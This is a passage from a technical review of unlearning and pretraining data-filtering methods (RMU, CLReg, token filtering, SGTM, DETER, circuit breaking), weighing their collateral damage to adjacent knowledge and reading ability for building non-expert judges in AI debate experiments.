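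Li and colleagues tried RMU on three other fields, using open textbooks as the unwanted text, and found that the loss in neighbouring subjects depends on how close they are to the removed one.

| Removed field | Score on the removed field | Neighbouring subject meant to be kept | Score on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | College and high-school mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |
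| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |

The law model lost more points on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, than on the law questions it was supposed to fail. This is partly a labeling problem, since few people would call jurisprudence a separate subject from law. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score, which was already low, by five points. That loss is more worrying because a judge without physics would still have to check the debaters' arithmetic.

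### Newer methods that report little loss

More recent work tries to reduce the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, propose CLReg, an extra term that can be added to existing methods:

L = α L_retain + γ L_forget + λ L_CL

To compute L_CL, they average the model's activations over a whole text, which gives one vector per text. They do this for an unwanted text (f), a paraphrase of it (f⁺) and a retained text (r). With s for the similarity of two vectors, σ for the logistic function and τ for a constant, each comparison contributes, up to a constant factor,

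−log σ([s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)] / τ).

This term is small when the unwanted text is much more similar to its own paraphrase than to the retained text. Minimising it groups the unwanted material together and separates it from everything else, so the rest of the objective can, in principle, suppress that material with less interference. Tang and Khanna apply the term in the model's later layers because it harmed retained abilities more in the earlier ones.

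The CLReg paper reports that adding CLReg to five unlearning methods improved the combined score in all 25 pairings of method and benchmark. In one case, a measure of the overlap between unwanted and retained material fell from 92.2 to 11.1. The paper also reports that scores on retained material did not suffer and that general capability was preserved.

These results are encouraging, but much of the evidence concerns a different task. The TOFU benchmark tests whether a model can forget invented authors, and MUSE tests whether it can forget particular books and news articles. Removing such texts is easier to define than removing a science. WMDP, which Tang and Khanna also used, is closer to what a judge would need. Low losses have also been reported before. RMU appeared to do very little collateral damage in 2024, until other researchers changed the test.

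Separating the removed subject from everything else is also somewhat at odds with producing a good judge, because debates constantly mix that subject with other material. "The drug lowered creatinine in 40 of 200 patients, which my opponent calls most of them" contains a medical term and an error that anyone could spot. If a model has learned to keep medical text far apart from ordinary text, it might treat the whole sentence as medical. This is only a conjecture about CLReg, but there is direct evidence of such a failure in RMU.

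### Questions that mix the removed subject with something else

Thaker and colleagues altered the MMLU questions on which RMU had done so well. In each question, they replaced only one of the three wrong options, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes covid, which appears often in the text that RMU was trained to forget. They first discarded the 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", including 21 from college biology, because the new option might have been a correct answer to them.

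The change should, if anything, make a question easier. Someone who knows nothing about cell division can still see that a virus is an unlikely answer to a question about it, which leaves three options to guess from instead of four. The original Zephyr-7B did generally improve. The RMU version lost nearly 30% on college biology and 28% across MMLU. These must be percentage points, because Thaker and colleagues describe the result as close to random, and a relative drop of 28% would have left the model at about 41%. A version of RMU with additional adversarial training to make the removal more robust did even worse, falling below chance in every category they tested.

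The loss is too large to be sampling error, and missing knowledge can't explain it either, because the same model had answered most of the original college biology questions correctly. One name in a wrong option was enough to disrupt how the model processed a question on another subject. RMU's forget loss would be expected to have this effect, because it turns some of the activations into noise, and the later layers then compute the answer from inputs that include that noise.

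The problem could be worse for a medical judge, because the MMLU questions contained one such term each, whereas a transcript about a blood-pressure drug would contain dozens. An honest debater who quotes a trial report accurately would supply most of them. The judge might then miss a contradiction that has nothing to do with medicine, even though it would have caught the same contradiction in a dispute about train timetables.

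"SARS-CoV-2" is probably an extreme choice, since it is very common in the unwanted papers but unusual elsewhere. A word like "dose" appears in many other contexts and may do less harm. Thaker and colleagues tested only one term, so it is unclear how quickly the effect weakens.

This failure would also be easy to overlook. The MMLU software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so even a model that could not write a coherent sentence returns an answer. Experimenters often read a debate judge's verdict in the same way, as a probability for each side. A judge with scrambled activations might stay near 50% throughout the debate, which looks the same as a working judge that lacks the removed knowledge and finds neither debater convincing.

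Thaker and colleagues found a related problem with TOFU's invented authors. They combined two questions into one prompt, the first about an author the model should have forgotten and the second about one it should remember. A model that had never seen the first author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. But a model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors replied that it wasn't sure it could help, and answered neither. A system that uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions often did the same. Both scored much lower on questions about the remembered author than when they were asked about that author alone.

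The combined prompt had less effect on models unlearned with gradient ascent. Their answers about the remembered author were about as good in that prompt as on their own, although they were weaker to begin with. This fits how the methods work, since ascent degrades the model somewhat everywhere, whereas methods that depend on recognising the subject leave most inputs alone and fail when the subject appears. An experimenter can measure a general decline in advance with a test of, say, history or arithmetic, but such a test would miss a failure set off by particular words, which will appear in the debates themselves.

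The standard scores do little to distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that reacts to the topic. In a further experiment, Thaker and colleagues left the model's knowledge intact and trained a simple classifier on half of the questions to tell WMDP questions from MMLU questions. On the other half, this set-up scored 31.7% on biosecurity, almost the same as RMU, and kept 69.4% on college biology and 49.4% on virology. It kept virology because the classifier's training examples labelled those questions as ones to retain. Such a model would be useless as a judge because every message in a medical debate would trigger the filter.

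### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice tests require only a letter, but a judge may have to explain its reasoning or question a debater. Ko and colleagues therefore looked at written answers. They searched for what they call knowledge holes, sensible questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the removed text does not contain the answer. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10. Answers graded 1 were usually incomplete or gibberish.

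Their first set of questions covered adjacent knowledge. They had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the unwanted texts. If an unwanted text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. After filtering, 161 questions remained for the three methods based on gradient ascent or preferences, which removed harmful answers about subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. For RMU, which removed biosecurity knowledge, 105 remained.

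| Method | Adjacent answers graded 1 | Average adjacent grade | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 75.2% | 7.26 → 2.26 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 7.26 → 3.45 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 31.7% | 7.26 → 3.66 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 7.85 → 4.50 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

None of the original models' answers to these questions received a 1. Negative preference optimisation did not lower the MMLU score, yet almost a third of the model's answers to adjacent questions were worthless. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose for the first three methods, probably because they had used its questions as retained text. This makes TruthfulQA a poor test of what the models had kept.

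The questions in this set did not depend on how the unlearned models behaved, so 75.2% is a real failure rate, though only for questions built around words from the unwanted texts. Such questions are a small share of what people ask a chatbot, but nearly everything in the transcript a medical judge reads would be built around such words. The keywords also included everyday verbs. A judge that has trouble with "mix" because the word appeared in a recipe for a bomb has lost some ordinary English that a lay person would still have.

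Ko and colleagues also report that 98.7% of the RMU model's answers received a 1 on a second set of questions, which they call latent knowledge. An automated search had generated questions and learned from the results which ones made the unlearned model fail. Ko and colleagues then kept only the questions that had received the highest reward, which went to valid questions that produced gibberish. After further filtering, 75 questions were left for RMU, and the model failed again on 74 of them. Because the set contains only questions that had already made the model fail, the result shows that the failures are repeatable, but it cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary question would cause one.

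The latent questions are still useful as examples. The original model answered them well, with an average grade of 7.75, and they were not just rewordings of one question. For RMU, Ko and colleagues found that the latent questions were similar in meaning to the adjacent ones, and they suggest that the search had mostly stayed near the removed subject. One of their examples for this model is a question about how virology relates to other sciences such as molecular biology and medicine. A person who has never studied virology could give a passable answer, but the unlearned model could not produce a coherent one. So for RMU, at least, the latent questions are weak evidence of damage in distant subjects and better evidence that the model breaks down on harmless general questions about the removed field.

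Ko and colleagues tried to repair such holes with further training of their LLMU model, which had stopped giving harmful answers altogether. Training on the failed questions cut the share of adjacent answers graded 1, the lowest grade, from 38.5% to zero. But when the training used KL divergence to pull the model back towards the original model's answers, 90% of its responses to the unwanted prompts became harmful again. With plain gradient descent on the same questions, only 10% did, but a new search then found another set of questions on which 65.5% of the repaired model's answers were graded 1.

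They also repeated the unlearning several times, each time adding some of the failed questions to the retained text. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the share of adjacent answers graded 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. For a medical judge, the equivalent of a harmful answer would be a correct answer about pharmacology. An experimenter who repaired the judge's understanding of ordinary sentences about kidneys would have to check again whether it still lacked the knowledge the debate was supposed to supply.

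## What is lost when a subject is left out of training

Data filtering avoids the damage that unlearning does to shared weights, because a model that was never trained on pharmacology has no knowledge of it to suppress. But a filter can also remove harmless text that it misclassifies as pharmacology, and the model then misses whatever else that text would have taught it.

Two measures describe these mistakes. Recall is the share of the subject's text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the removed text that really belongs to the subject. Poor recall leaves a medical judge with some pharmacology, while poor precision causes collateral loss. If a filter removes a fraction r of the training text with precision p, the harmless fraction it wastes is

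r(1 − p).

A stricter filter has higher recall but usually lower precision. The damage also depends on what remains in the training data. Thousands of pages explain long division, so losing a few of them does no harm. But a medical filter would probably remove most pages that explain what kidneys do.

### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage richer in instructions and specialised material. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP test's collection of unwanted biology text, and a filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.

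This rule alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. In one version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and reinstated those it classified as harmless. It reinstated almost half of them, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. If the same proportion of flagged documents was harmless in the main stage, where the classifier was not used, the rule unnecessarily removed about 4% of the documents there.

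*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, which would mean that 4.7% of the training data was removed unnecessarily. The paper attributes the 44% to the classifier, but the 8% removal it connects with that figure came from the keyword rule. Either way, O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

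A keyword rule can remove unrelated material along with the subject it targets. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention pathogens and salmonella in a single sentence on food safety. If both terms are on the list, the rule removes the whole article from the training data, including everything it explains about irrigation and energy use.

### How far "no observed degradation" reaches

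O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". They compared filtered and unfiltered models on MMLU without its biology subjects, on MMLU's high-school and college biology, and on three tests of more basic abilities. PIQA tests knowledge of how to carry out everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday situation. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people can guess that word only after reading the whole passage.

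O'Brien and colleagues' claim that they observed no effects covers only unrelated abilities, not school biology, the adjacent knowledge a medical judge would need most. They also describe the effects on general abilities as "minor" in one caption, which is slightly weaker than saying they observed none.

Their version of MMLU without biology leaves out only four of the 57 subjects. Anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine remain. If the filter had lowered the score on each of these by ten points, the average over the remaining 53 subjects would have fallen by only 0.75 points.

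The biology test, with 454 high-school and college questions, is too short to rule out a moderate loss. Two models trained separately will disagree on more answers by chance than a model and its unlearned copy would. If they disagreed on a third of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about √151/454, or 2.7 points, so a real loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

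The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, with some of the remaining text repeated to make up the difference. This extra training on everything except the removed subject could hide a small loss elsewhere.

Of the general tests, LAMBADA comes closest to measuring what a judge does, but its passages are short and contain no technical dispute. None of the tests put the removed subject's vocabulary into a question about something else, which is the change that revealed the damage from RMU. The models did well on biology questions when a passage supplied the answer, so their reading ability seems to survive better than it does under RMU. But O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to hold a conversation, and nobody has tested whether they could follow a debate.

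### Leaving out single tokens

Document filtering wastes a lot of text when a subject is scattered across many documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Only about 23% of their training documents, which were educational web pages, contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. If the documents are of similar length, removing the marked ones also discards non-medical text that makes up about 9% of the training text.

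Token filtering keeps the documents and changes what the model learns from them. In the version called loss masking, the training loss becomes

L = −(1/T) Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads medical tokens, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In the other version, removal, a blank placeholder also takes the place of each medical token, so the model never sees the word.

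A wrong label does more harm under removal than under loss masking. Rathi and Radford wanted labels to cover whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just the technical word. Under loss masking, the model loses one chance to practise predicting "insert". Under removal, it also has to predict the rest of the sentence with that word missing. Ordinary words like "insert" appear in so many other places that one such error hardly matters. The harm could be much greater for a word such as "kidney", which mostly appears near medical terms.

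Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features that people can interpret, such as references to health. Running the autoencoder on all the text would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on its labels. The classifier's labels differed from the autoencoder's on about 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's labels were themselves imperfect.

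Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than models trained with document filtering. Filtering more tokens suppressed medicine further but made the models worse at everything else too, and every setting caused some loss of ability outside medicine.

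Filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no visible effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science.

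These test scores come from a single model size because the smaller models were too weak for the tests to be informative, even when trained on unfiltered data. The 1.8-billion-parameter models are also weak, so they had little biology knowledge to lose.

Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine also doesn't match the line between what lay people know and what they don't. The filter targets human physiology, including the fact that kidneys filter blood, but not public health and epidemiology, where the hazard ratio is a standard tool. A judge trained this way might understand the trial statistics in a dispute over a blood-pressure drug but not know what kidneys are for, roughly the reverse of a typical lay person.

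### Answers to ordinary health questions

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and then asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each answer yes or no for relevance, coherence and correctness. Coherence meant only that the answer read like fluent English, even if it made no logical sense. An answer could count as correct without addressing the question, as long as its statements were true.

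Rathi and Radford's two descriptions of the result do not quite agree. In their main text, token filtering made answers four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct. In the figure caption, correctness fell by up to twenty times, and relevance and coherence by three times. "Up to" may refer to the worse of the two versions of token filtering, but that would not explain why one passage has four and the other three. A cautious summary is that correctness fell at least tenfold and the other two measures three- to fourfold. The difference between a tenfold and a twentyfold drop is small in absolute terms. If the unfiltered model were correct 60% of the time, the filtered one would be correct 6% or 3% of the time.

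The fall in coherence is more worrying for anyone who wants a non-expert judge, because a lay person who has never heard of bone cysts can still speak coherent English. One filtered model called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". The filtered models' English broke down mainly on medical topics. On everyday instructions unrelated to medicine, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, with a very slight decline measured in a single training run.

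Rathi and Radford print answers to five randomly chosen questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a rare illness usually caused by contaminated food, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with removal described repeated cell division. The loss-masked model also gave lung cancer as the most common cause of lung cancer. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, every filtered model wrote about temperatures, as if "cold" meant cold weather.

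Rathi and Radford did not put these questions to lay people, so a comparison with them has to rely on common sense. Most adults who lived through the pandemic could say that Covid is an infection and that a test can tell it apart from a cold. Many would not know what an arterial thrombus is, but they would say so, or guess from "arterial" that it has something to do with blood. The people asking the questions also have some knowledge, since someone who asks whether diabetic retinopathy can be corrected already knows that it is a medical condition.

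The model trained with document filtering answered some questions more like a lay person. It wrongly named salmonella as a cause of botulism but correctly linked the disease to contaminated food, and it suggested blood thinners for the thrombus. It also described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare problem with the pancreas. Five questions are too few to rank the methods, but the filter that removes less medical content may well produce the more realistic non-expert.

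These answers probably understate how well the models would do as judges. A model writing about botulism has to produce the words it was never trained to predict, while a judge mostly reads and can give its verdict as a single letter.

A judge should also admit when it does not know something. Rathi and Radford trained the chat models to decline health questions while answering other questions normally. The model trained with removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase on other questions. The document-filtered model declined other questions almost as often as health questions, so training it to admit ignorance about medicine would produce a judge that also refuses unrelated questions.

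### Storing a subject where it can be erased

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced, keeps the unwanted text in training but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of weights. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. With θ_s for the reserved weights and θ_r for the rest, training depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

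- Text about the removed subject updates only θ_s.
- Text that is clearly about something else runs with θ_s switched off and updates only θ_r.
- All remaining text updates both.

After training, the developer sets θ_s to zero, and most of the subject goes with it.

If the classifier labels an article on baking as biology because it discusses yeast, whatever the model learns from that article goes into θ_s and disappears at the end. Some ordinary knowledge can disappear even without a labeling error, because most harmless text falls into the last group and can also leave traces in θ_s.

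SGTM is less affected when the classifier misses relevant text. Once θ_s has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject still mostly updates θ_s. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from small models trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, up to 40% of the Spanish text went unlabelled. The retained weights learned as much from that text as they would have from ordinary training on 0.5% to 2% as much Spanish. A developer could therefore label only the clearest cases, which should lead to fewer mistakes like the one about baking.

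In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They tested adjacent knowledge on those three additional topics and general knowledge on culture, geography and history.

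They express each loss as a compute penalty. For unfiltered models, loss on a given topic falls with training compute C as

ℓ = αC^(−β).

If a filtered model predicts chemistry articles as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less compute, its penalty on chemistry is 38%.

On adjacent topics, the penalty was 7% for the weak filter, 38% for SGTM and 67% for the strict filter. The strict filter's penalty was the largest because it removed the articles on those topics. The weak filter's 7% shows that removing biology alone makes a model somewhat worse at medicine and chemistry, even if every article labelled as medicine or chemistry stays in the training data. On biology itself, the penalties were 95% for the weak filter, 96% for the strict filter and 99% for SGTM.

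On general topics, both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, by the equivalent of 10% more compute for the weak filter and 15% for the strict filter. Filtering had freed training time, which was used for more text about culture, geography and history. The models in *Deep Ignorance* may have had the same advantage. SGTM had a penalty on general topics, which Shilov and colleagues give as 6% in some places and 5% in another. They describe it as the extra computation needed to mask gradients, but they calculated it from the finished model's loss, so it measures slightly poorer learning.

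A compute penalty can make a small change in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If β were 0.1 (an illustrative value), a 38% penalty would multiply the loss by 0.62^(−0.1), an increase of about 5%. A 38% penalty does not mean that the model has forgotten 38% of its chemistry. Shilov and colleagues applied a correction before measuring, because erasing θ_s can make the model assign absurdly low probabilities to some words. A judge without this correction might do worse.

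Unlike filtering, SGTM produces a model with the subject and a model without it from a single training run, which is useful for oversight experiments. The two could serve as a knowledgeable debater and an ignorant judge that share most of their weights. With the standard settings, however, the model had a biology penalty of 85% even before the erasure. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, with a 3% penalty on adjacent topics and a slight gain on general ones. Erasing θ_s then raised the biology penalty to 88%. Shilov and colleagues present these as early findings.

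### Training against the subject as well

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine document filtering with gradient ascent. They rank documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones until they have removed 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they apply one ascent step on documents from the most medical quarter of the removed text. The aim is to prevent anyone from restoring the knowledge with further training. In the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, restoring it took about 20 times as much medical text as after document filtering alone.

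Nobody is likely to attack a judge in this way, so the effect on other abilities matters more for an oversight experiment. With DETER, if the classifier wrongly ranks a physics article among the most medical documents, the model both misses the article and learns to predict it badly.

Details of the removal method can greatly affect how much adjacent knowledge is lost. An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, uses running averages of past gradients to shape each step. In a model with 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi compared keeping separate averages for ordinary and ascent steps with sharing one set between them. The loss on biology papers rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.6 with shared ones. For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a total loss of 11.5. The two models' losses on general text differed by only 0.01, so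 an experimenter who checked only general text would have accepted a judge that had lost the ability to predict biology papers.

Even with separate averages, that small model's loss rose more on biology papers than on medical papers, where it rose by only 0.47. Document filtering alone also raised the loss in small models 1.3 to 1.4 times as much on biology papers as on medical papers. Results on test questions were more favourable, with performance falling much more in medicine than in biology.

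### What the scores show and hide

The studies used different tests, so results are comparable only within a single study. The figures from Glarou and Jaggi in the table are for their largest models and show the rise in −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer. A higher number means a larger loss.

| Method | Study and model size | Removed subject | Adjacent knowledge | General abilities |
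|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter on documents | O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | Dangerous biology, substantially reduced | Tested on school and college biology, which the claim of no degradation does not cover | No degradation observed, or "minor" effects |
| Token filtering | Rathi and Radford, 1.8B | Medicine, near guessing on two exams | Slight fall in biology | No visible fall on MMLU |
| Weak document filter | Shilov and colleagues, 254M | Biology, 95% penalty | 7% penalty | 10% gain |
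| Strict document filter | Same | 96% penalty | 67% penalty | 15% gain |
| SGTM | Same | 99% penalty | 38% penalty | 5–6% penalty |
| Document filtering | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03B | Medicine, +1.27 | Biology, +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | Same | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | Same | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | Same | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Document filtering did the least damage to biology in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, but it also removed the least medical knowledge. Dividing the biology figure by the medical one gives 0.35 for document filtering, 0.33 for token filtering, 0.24 for RMU and 0.14 for DETER. By this measure, DETER was the most selective. The ranking could change on questions that mix medicine with something else. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so the smaller differences in the last column are probably noise. For example,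 document filtering raised the general figure by 0.03 at two model sizes but lowered it by 0.10 at another.

Token filtering raised the biology figure by 1.01, equivalent to dividing a probability by about 2.7, whereas Rathi and Radford found only a slight fall in biology accuracy with the same kind of filter. The models and the share of filtered text differed, but multiple-choice accuracy probably also understates this kind of loss.

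Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 50% and the others 20%, 20% and 10%. After filtering, it gives the correct option 36% and the others 26%, 25% and 13%. The model still chooses correctly, so its score does not change, but it is much less confident. In a debate, an opponent with a plausible false argument might then need to overcome a gap of only ten points to win.

Model size limits all of this evidence. The models from which researchers removed medicine have at most 1.8 billion parameters, and the Wikipedia model has 254 million. Only the models in *Deep Ignorance* are about as large as the seven-billion-parameter model that Kenton and colleagues used as one of their weak judges. A larger model might lose less adjacent knowledge, because it can learn more from the text that remains. It might also learn more medicine from the few passages that a filter misses.

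Finding out what a judge loses when a subject is left out of training would be expensive, because someone would have to train a capable judge from scratch for each subject. Filtering a subject such as medicine out of only the last stage of training wouldn't be enough. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting to filter only after 40% of training made the filter about ten times less effective.

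## Whether the judge can still read about the removed subject

A judge in a medical debate has to follow what the debaters say, though it needs no medical facts of its own. This takes at least three abilities. General reading comprehension means following a text on any subject. Extraction means finding an answer that a text on the removed subject states outright, such as how many patients' creatinine rose. Weighing means deciding which of two conflicting texts on that subject to believe.

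A model can lose either its general reading comprehension or its ability to extract answers about the removed subject while keeping the other. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seem to have kept their general reading comprehension, since one scored 54.1% on the LAMBADA reading test, compared with 51.9% for the unfiltered model. Whether a model can still extract answers about the removed subject depends heavily on the removal method.

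### Questions with and without the abstract

O'Brien and colleagues tested extraction directly. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's collection of unwanted text and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They gave the questions to the models both closed-book and open-book.

They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. To prevent lucky guessing, they told Claude which letter should be correct and asked it not to make that option the longest, since always choosing the longest option gets 46% right on WMDP's own biology questions.

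In the open-book version, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. O'Brien and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state percentages. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, often failed even though the text they were given contained the answer.

This was a fairly demanding test for the filtered models because they had seen relatively little text with this vocabulary. The abstracts came from the same collection that supplied the filter's 6,178 key terms. The models could probably answer anyway because text on every subject teaches models to match a question to a sentence in a passage. They had also practised the format, since about 17% of the tokens in their final training stage came from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks with many multiple-choice questions.

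It is less clear how much understanding the questions required. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but they asked Claude for a challenging question, suitable for a PhD-level open-book test, that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If Claude wrote questions that hard, the filtered models' performance was impressive. If the questions were as easy as O'Brien and colleagues say, a model could often succeed by choosing the option whose words best matched the abstract. Scores from human non-experts on the same questions would help to settle this and show whether the filtered models read such abstracts about as well as a lay person.

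The similarity between the filtered and unfiltered models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the unfiltered model knew little about the subject either. It scored 43.2% on the WMDP biology questions that are hardest to guess from the options alone, while the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Background knowledge could make a bigger difference to reading if the unfiltered model were an expert.

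### Why circuit breaking blocks reading

Like RMU, circuit breaking acts on a model's activations. O'Brien and colleagues added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, at six of the model's 32 layers. With h(t) for the original activations at one of these layers when the model reads token t, and h′(t) for the activations with the adapters in place, training has two aims:

- On retained text, keep h′(t) close to h(t).
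- On unwanted text, bring the cosine similarity of h′(t) and h(t) close to zero.

When the cosine similarity is zero, the new activations are at right angles to the original ones, so they no longer point even partly in the original direction. Unlike RMU, which has a single target vector, circuit breaking allows any direction unrelated to the original one. O'Brien and colleagues say that circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations when the model detects the unwanted subject, and the same is true of RMU.

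Suppose someone has applied circuit breaking to a judge's medical knowledge, and a debater quotes a trial report: "Creatinine rose in 40 of 200 patients." The judge must work out how many patients had a rise. An ordinary model's later layers compare the question with the quotation, find the matching words and retrieve the number beside them. In the altered judge, the activations for "creatinine" are scrambled in both places, and those for "40" may be too, because the number appears in a medical sentence. Quoting more of the report doesn't help, because the added text is also the kind that triggers the scrambling.

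A filtered model has no such trigger. Even if its training data almost never included the word "creatinine", the judge can still match the word in the question to the same word in the quotation and report the number, as it could with the name of an unfamiliar character in a story.

This explanation fits the results, although the open-book test did not examine the mechanism. It is more plausible because these models were trained without most of the unwanted biology. Circuit breaking had little knowledge left to remove, so its main effect on the open-book test must have been to impair the models' use of the text.

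O'Brien and colleagues treat that as an advantage, because a user could otherwise give a filtered model dangerous papers to read. They also say the filtered model's behaviour could be useful to a company that connects the model to a restricted database for trusted users only, since the model would then use knowledge it does not possess. A debate judge is in much the same position, except that the debaters supply the information and some of it is false.

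Harmless training can undo circuit breaking, which is a further drawback for oversight experiments. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped suppressing the unwanted biology. The filtered models' scores did not improve. Training a circuit-broken judge to give verdicts in a particular format might therefore restore some of its medical knowledge by accident.

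### Unlearned models that cannot use a supplied fact

Other unlearning methods also damage extraction, to varying degrees. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on two open models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They had the models unlearn 5% of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, then asked about the forgotten authors with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

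RMU and two methods based on gradient ascent reduced Gemma's score when the fact was supplied to almost zero. The least damaging method lowered it by 15.5% relative to the original model. On Qwen, five of the six methods lowered the score by 13.4% to 100%.

UNDIAL was the exception on Qwen, and it also preserved extraction comparatively well on Gemma. It trains the model towards new target probabilities for the unwanted text. Peng and colleagues think this does less harm than penalising the text, because the model learns an alternative instead of having the content suppressed wherever it appears. But UNDIAL was worse than RMU and negative preference optimisation at stopping the model from answering from memory. A judge produced this way might read medical text well but retain some of the medical knowledge that was supposed to be removed.

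One example shows how differently the methods fail. Peng and colleagues asked Gemma how a fictional author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, works his native Kuwait into his French writing. The prompt stated that he draws on Middle Eastern culture and his experiences growing up in Kuwait City. After UNDIAL, the model answered correctly. After RMU, it repeated the syllable "den". After negative preference optimisation, it mentioned elements of Middle Eastern culture but added an invented "Gulf-Fieber". After gradient ascent with a term to protect retained text, it produced several of the right words, broken up by stray characters.

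The last two models had evidently understood part of the supplied sentence but couldn't turn it into an acceptable answer. A judge may not need to write such an answer, because it can give its verdict as a single letter. Peng and colleagues' examples also supply the sentence that the model has been trained not to produce, and a correct answer repeats much of it. A model that understood the sentence could therefore still score badly because it avoids writing those words.

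Methods that scramble activations, however, probably impair more than the model's writing. The circuit-broken models in *Deep Ignorance* often failed even when they only had to choose an option. RMU also disrupted multiple-choice answers when a single wrong option contained a term from the unwanted text.

### Training a model to forget a fact but still read it

Peng and colleagues were able to restore most of the lost ability by adding a term to the unlearning objective. In simplified form, training minimises

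L_forget + λ_r L_retain + λ_c D(q, c).

Here q is a question about a forgotten fact, and c is a text that states the fact. D is the KL divergence between the original model's answer and the altered model's answer when both receive q and c. The forget term still trains the altered model not to answer q without c, while the new term trains it to match the original model's answer when c is present.

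They added this term to three methods, including RMU. The table shows the grades, out of 1, for answers with the fact supplied.

| Model | Average of three methods | Average with the added term | RMU | RMU with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.54 | 0.98 | below 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.97 | below 0.05 | 0.97 |

RMU accounts for much of the improvement in the averages. If its score was between 0 and 0.05, the other two methods must have averaged about 0.8 on Gemma and 0.9 on Qwen before the change. The added term had little effect on forgetting. Grades for answers from memory shifted by about two percentage points on Gemma and three on Qwen, and performance on other material hardly changed.

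So a model can unlearn a subject and still be able to read about it. Ordinary unlearning objectives don't protect this ability, but training that does protect it can restore it. This is probably the most useful unlearning result so far for anyone who wants to make a judge from an existing model.

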